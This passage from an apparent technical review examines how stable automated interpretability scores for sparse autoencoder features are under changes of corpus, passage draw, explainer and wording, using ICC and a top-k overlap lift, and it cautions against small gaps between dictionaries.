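When a feature has two scores, the variance within it is half the squared difference between them, which averages 0.0056 over the four features. The variance of the four features' average scores is 0.0088, but noise inflates this by half of 0.0056, so the variance between features is about 0.0059. The ICC is $0.0059/(0.0059+0.0056)$, or 0.51. The mean is the same in both draws, but the best feature changes from A to C.

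Van der Ben and colleagues report results for detection and fuzzing, and call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Draw | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

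Detection scores barely depended on how an explanation was phrased, even though it would have been easy for a language model to react to particular words. The paraphrases came from the same model as the scores, which could have made them look more stable than they were. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, the ICC for detection was still 0.87. New passages, by contrast, changed the scores so much that little agreement remained. Simulation and purity did even worse under new draws, with ICCs of about zero or slightly below. (An estimated ICC can be negative if a feature's repeated scores differ more than the scores of different features do.)

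Fuzzing was unreliable whatever changed, but its average scores were only 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia and about 0.52 on Apertus, whereas Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76. If nearly every explanation scores close to chance, there is little lasting difference between features to detect. This version apparently put the wrong marks inside activating passages, an arrangement with which EleutherAI's scorers had already failed. The result is a good reason to distrust this implementation, but it is weaker evidence about versions of fuzzing in which scorers do well.

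### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora. Similar averages don't show whether the same features score highest on each corpus, so van der Ben and colleagues compared lists of the $k$ highest-scoring features. They divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one, then divided the result by its approximate value for random lists, $k/(2N-k)$, where $N$ is the number of features tested. They call this final ratio the lift.

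About 190 features were active in all four corpora. With that many features, two random top-ten lists have an expected overlap of 10/370, or 0.027. If the lists share two features, the overlap is 2/18, or 0.111, and the lift is 4.1. The average lift between corpora for detection on Pythia was 4.3, so two corpora typically shared about two of their ten best features. On Apertus the lift was 9.2, which corresponds to about four shared features.

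Between draws from the same corpus, the lift on Pythia was 2.1, which amounts to less than one shared feature out of ten on average. On Apertus it was 1.0, the level expected by chance. Between paraphrases, the lift on Pythia was 43, or about nine shared features out of ten. Anyone who picks the ten best-scoring features for closer study may therefore get an almost entirely different ten after redrawing the passages.

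The two explainers on Pythia have an ICC of 0.75, which is close to good, but their lift of 2.6 corresponds to a single shared feature. This is probably because the scores are coarse. With ten activating passages, ten distractors and yes/no answers, a score can change only in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation across features in this experiment was also about 0.05, so most features had one of only a few scores. Many must have been tied near the top, and the choice among them was arbitrary.

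The ICC has a limitation of its own. It depends on how different the features are, as well as on how noisy the test is. If the four features in the example above were half as far apart and the noise stayed the same, the ICC would drop from 0.51 to 0.21. To separate the two, one can estimate how much a single feature's score typically moves. If $s$ is the standard deviation of scores across features within one version of the test, that movement is roughly $s\sqrt{1-\text{ICC}}$. For detection on Pythia, the published figures give:

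| What changed | Standard deviation across features | ICC | Typical movement of one feature's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.114 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Draw | 0.056 | 0.18 | 0.051 |
| Explainer | 0.053 | 0.75 | 0.027 |
| Wording | 0.110 | 0.82 | 0.046 |

A new draw moved scores about as much as a new wording did. The ICC for draws is much lower than the ICC for wordings mainly because the features in the draw experiment had very similar scores. Changing the corpus moved scores about twice as much as a new draw did, although the ICCs for corpus and draws are almost equal. A low ICC is a good reason not to rank the features, but ICCs from different experiments don't show which choice changes scores most.

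Much of the instability under new draws probably comes from the small size of the test. If researchers average the scores from $m$ independent draws, the ICC becomes

$$\text{ICC}_m=\frac{m\,\text{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

With ten draws, or 200 passages per feature, the ICC for detection would rise from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus. Reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature, so their rankings are likely to be more stable than these. But they used only one explanation per feature, so the gain could be smaller.

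Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their own tests, by default with new draws, before they interpret differences. They advise treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. They also show that comparing the explanations cannot replace repeating the tests. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description of algebraic equations. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

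### New activating passages or new distractors

Van der Ben and colleagues never changed the distractors alone. For each feature, they used ten random non-activating passages from the corpus under test as distractors. Changing the corpus therefore also changed the explanation, the activating passages and the distractors. When they redrew the activating passages, they also generated a new explanation, and they don't say whether the distractors stayed the same. The experiment on wording is the only one in which they clearly kept all the passages fixed.

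This implies that the choice of passages matters, but it doesn't show which passages are responsible. If the scorer was strict, the activating passages are the more likely source of noise. For example, a hit rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would give a balanced accuracy of 0.625, close to the averages in the experiment on draws. Activating passages would then account for 82% of the sampling variance.

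Researchers could test how much scores depend on the choice of activating passages and how much on the choice of distractors. For each feature, they would keep the explanation fixed, take two sets of activating passages and two sets of distractors, and score all four combinations. If scores changed mainly with the distractors, adding more distractors would be the best way to make the test reliable.

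On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw of passages and −0.12 in another. If each of the roughly 240 features had received its own independent set of passages, the random differences would mostly have cancelled in the average, so something must have affected many features in the same direction. A reused random seed may have selected the same positions from every feature's list of strongest passages, as reused seeds did with the marks in Neuronpedia's fuzzing items. In the model of the score, this effect would be part of $c_s$, so testing more features would not remove it.

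None of these experiments included close distractors. Distractors from neighbouring features lowered EleutherAI's detection scores by about 0.3, nine times the range of Pythia averages across corpora. Two papers that use different kinds of distractors can therefore report very different averages for the same dictionary. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that covers the corpus, the activating passages, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. It should also include the scorer and the number and kind of distractors.

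### Features that belong to one corpus

A feature's score may legitimately change with the corpus. A feature that is active on legal language might be easy to describe from a collection with many contracts and hard to describe from computer code, where it is active only on the occasional licence notice. Both scores could be accurate for their own corpus, and averaging them would hide a real difference.

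Van der Ben and colleagues accept this reading for some features. In one of their examples, the explainer described a Pythia feature as bacterial species and infections on the Pile, and as computer viruses on GitHub code. The two explanations differ in meaning, but their detection scores were close, at 0.60 and 0.65. Each explanation may be right about its own corpus and incomplete as a description of the feature.

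They doubt that specialization explains everything, because they also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar collections of general web text. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the Pile is a mixture of sources, and its strongest passages for a feature could come from a kind of text that is rare in C4.

The experiment on draws found low agreement even within the Pile alone. Changing the corpus also changes the passages, so some of the disagreement between corpora must come from the new draw. But a feature's detection score on Pythia typically moved by about 0.05 between draws and 0.105 between corpora, so new draws account for only about a quarter of the movement between corpora, measured as variance. The rest could come from specialized features, from explanations that fit only one corpus, or from differences between the two experiments,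 which used different ranges of activation strength.

To tell these apart, researchers could test each explanation on every corpus, including those not used to write it. Suppose the explanation written from the Pile scores 0.65 on the Pile and 0.52 on code, while the explanation written from code scores 0.52 on the Pile and 0.65 on code. If this pattern persisted over several draws, it would show that the feature has a different describable meaning in each corpus. If both explanations scored 0.65 on the Pile and 0.52 on code, the feature would be harder to recognise in code.

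The corpus also determines which features get a score. Of the Pythia features that van der Ben and colleagues sampled, 258 were active at least once in their Pile sample, but only 215 were in their Wikipedia sample. Requiring ten activating passages reduced these numbers to 143 and 131. An average over the remaining features leaves out features that rarely activate, which may be easier or harder to explain than the rest.

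### Two dictionaries that differ by 0.02

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices in the pipeline cause more variance in scores than the kind of autoencoder does. In seven of their eight combinations of model and metric, the kind of autoencoder accounted for 0% to 3% of the variance they attributed to these choices. The exception was detection on Apertus, where the share was 11% in the main text and 15% in the appendix.

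These variance shares aren't enough to interpret a difference between averages. On Pythia, average detection scores varied by 0.033 across corpora, 0.018 across draws, 0.011 across wordings and 0.006 across explainers. They varied by 0.021 across the three kinds of autoencoder, more than across any of the other choices except the corpus. The variance shares must mostly reflect changes in individual features' scores that largely cancel out in an average.

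The largest gap on Pythia was between BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features per token, and Matryoshka, which trains a series of nested dictionaries. The standard autoencoder scored almost the same as BatchTopK. Each dictionary had 16,384 features.

| Dictionary | Average detection score | Standard deviation across features |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.657 | 0.095 |
| Matryoshka | 0.678 | 0.126 |

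With about 250 features from each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.095^2}{250}+\frac{0.126^2}{250}}\approx 0.010$$

The 95% interval for the gap of 0.021 is roughly 0.001 to 0.041. If feature sampling were the only source of error, the gap would be just barely statistically significant. Testing 1,000 features from each would halve the standard error.

But the published averages show more error than this. The BatchTopK dictionary also appears in the experiments on corpora, explainers and wording, and one version in each apparently used the same set-up, with the Pile as the corpus and Gemini Flash as the explainer. The four averages for what should be the same measurement were 0.643, 0.655, 0.657 and 0.671. Their standard deviation is 0.011, about twice what the sampling of features would produce. With that much error, single measurements of two equally interpretable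 dictionaries would differ by at least 0.021 about a quarter of the time.

The discrepancy is larger on Apertus. The BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.700 in the comparison of autoencoders, where the other two averaged about 0.62, but it averaged 0.617 in the experiment on explainers. Some unreported difference between the experiments probably caused this gap, which is as large as BatchTopK's apparent advantage over the other dictionaries.

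Repeated measurements can be much more consistent. In Chanin's runs of SAEBench's test, scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004, so a gap of 0.02 would be reliable there. Researchers need to measure how much scores vary between runs of their own pipeline, because a figure from another one may be several times too small.

Even a repeatable gap between two dictionaries might exist only on one corpus or with one kind of distractor. Researchers can check this by scoring both dictionaries in several set-ups and calculating the gap in each. The table below shows two invented outcomes with the same average gap.

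| Set-up | Gap, outcome 1 | Gap, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, random distractors | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Web text, close distractors | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Encyclopedia, random distractors | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Encyclopedia, close distractors | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 95% interval | 0.007 to 0.033 | −0.045 to 0.085 |

In the first outcome, the same dictionary scores higher every time. In the second, one dictionary does better with random distractors and slightly worse with close ones, which suggests that its explanations are broader. The average gap of 0.02 would then only reflect how many tests used each kind of distractor. The intervals are only a rough guide because they treat the four set-ups as a random sample of possible ones.

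The two dictionaries also need comparable samples of features. Suppose researchers sample 300 features from each and find enough activating passages to test 240 features in dictionary A but only 150 in dictionary B. The tested features average 0.66 in A and 0.68 in B. If the 90 rarest of A's tested features average 0.62, the other 150 average 0.684, slightly above B's average. Researchers could detect this problem by reporting how many features had too few passages to test and by comparing features of similar frequency.

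Finally, a difference in scores between two dictionaries may not be due to their designs. Among the Apertus dictionaries, the Matryoshka dictionary has 51,200 features and the other two have 65,536, and training lasted between 140,000 and 300,000 steps. The reported sparsity implies that about 6% of the standard autoencoder's features are active on a token, compared with 0.2% for BatchTopK. Any of these differences could affect the scores.

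Two autoencoders of the same design can also have different average scores just because their training started from different random numbers. If that alone gives the averages a standard deviation of 0.01, three autoencoders of each design would not be enough to establish a gap of 0.02 between two designs at the 95% level, but five of each would. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each autoencoder, so training ten would take about 120. Scoring is much cheaper. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, running detection on 1,000 features from each of two dictionaries, with 200 passages per feature and four set-ups, would cost less than $100.
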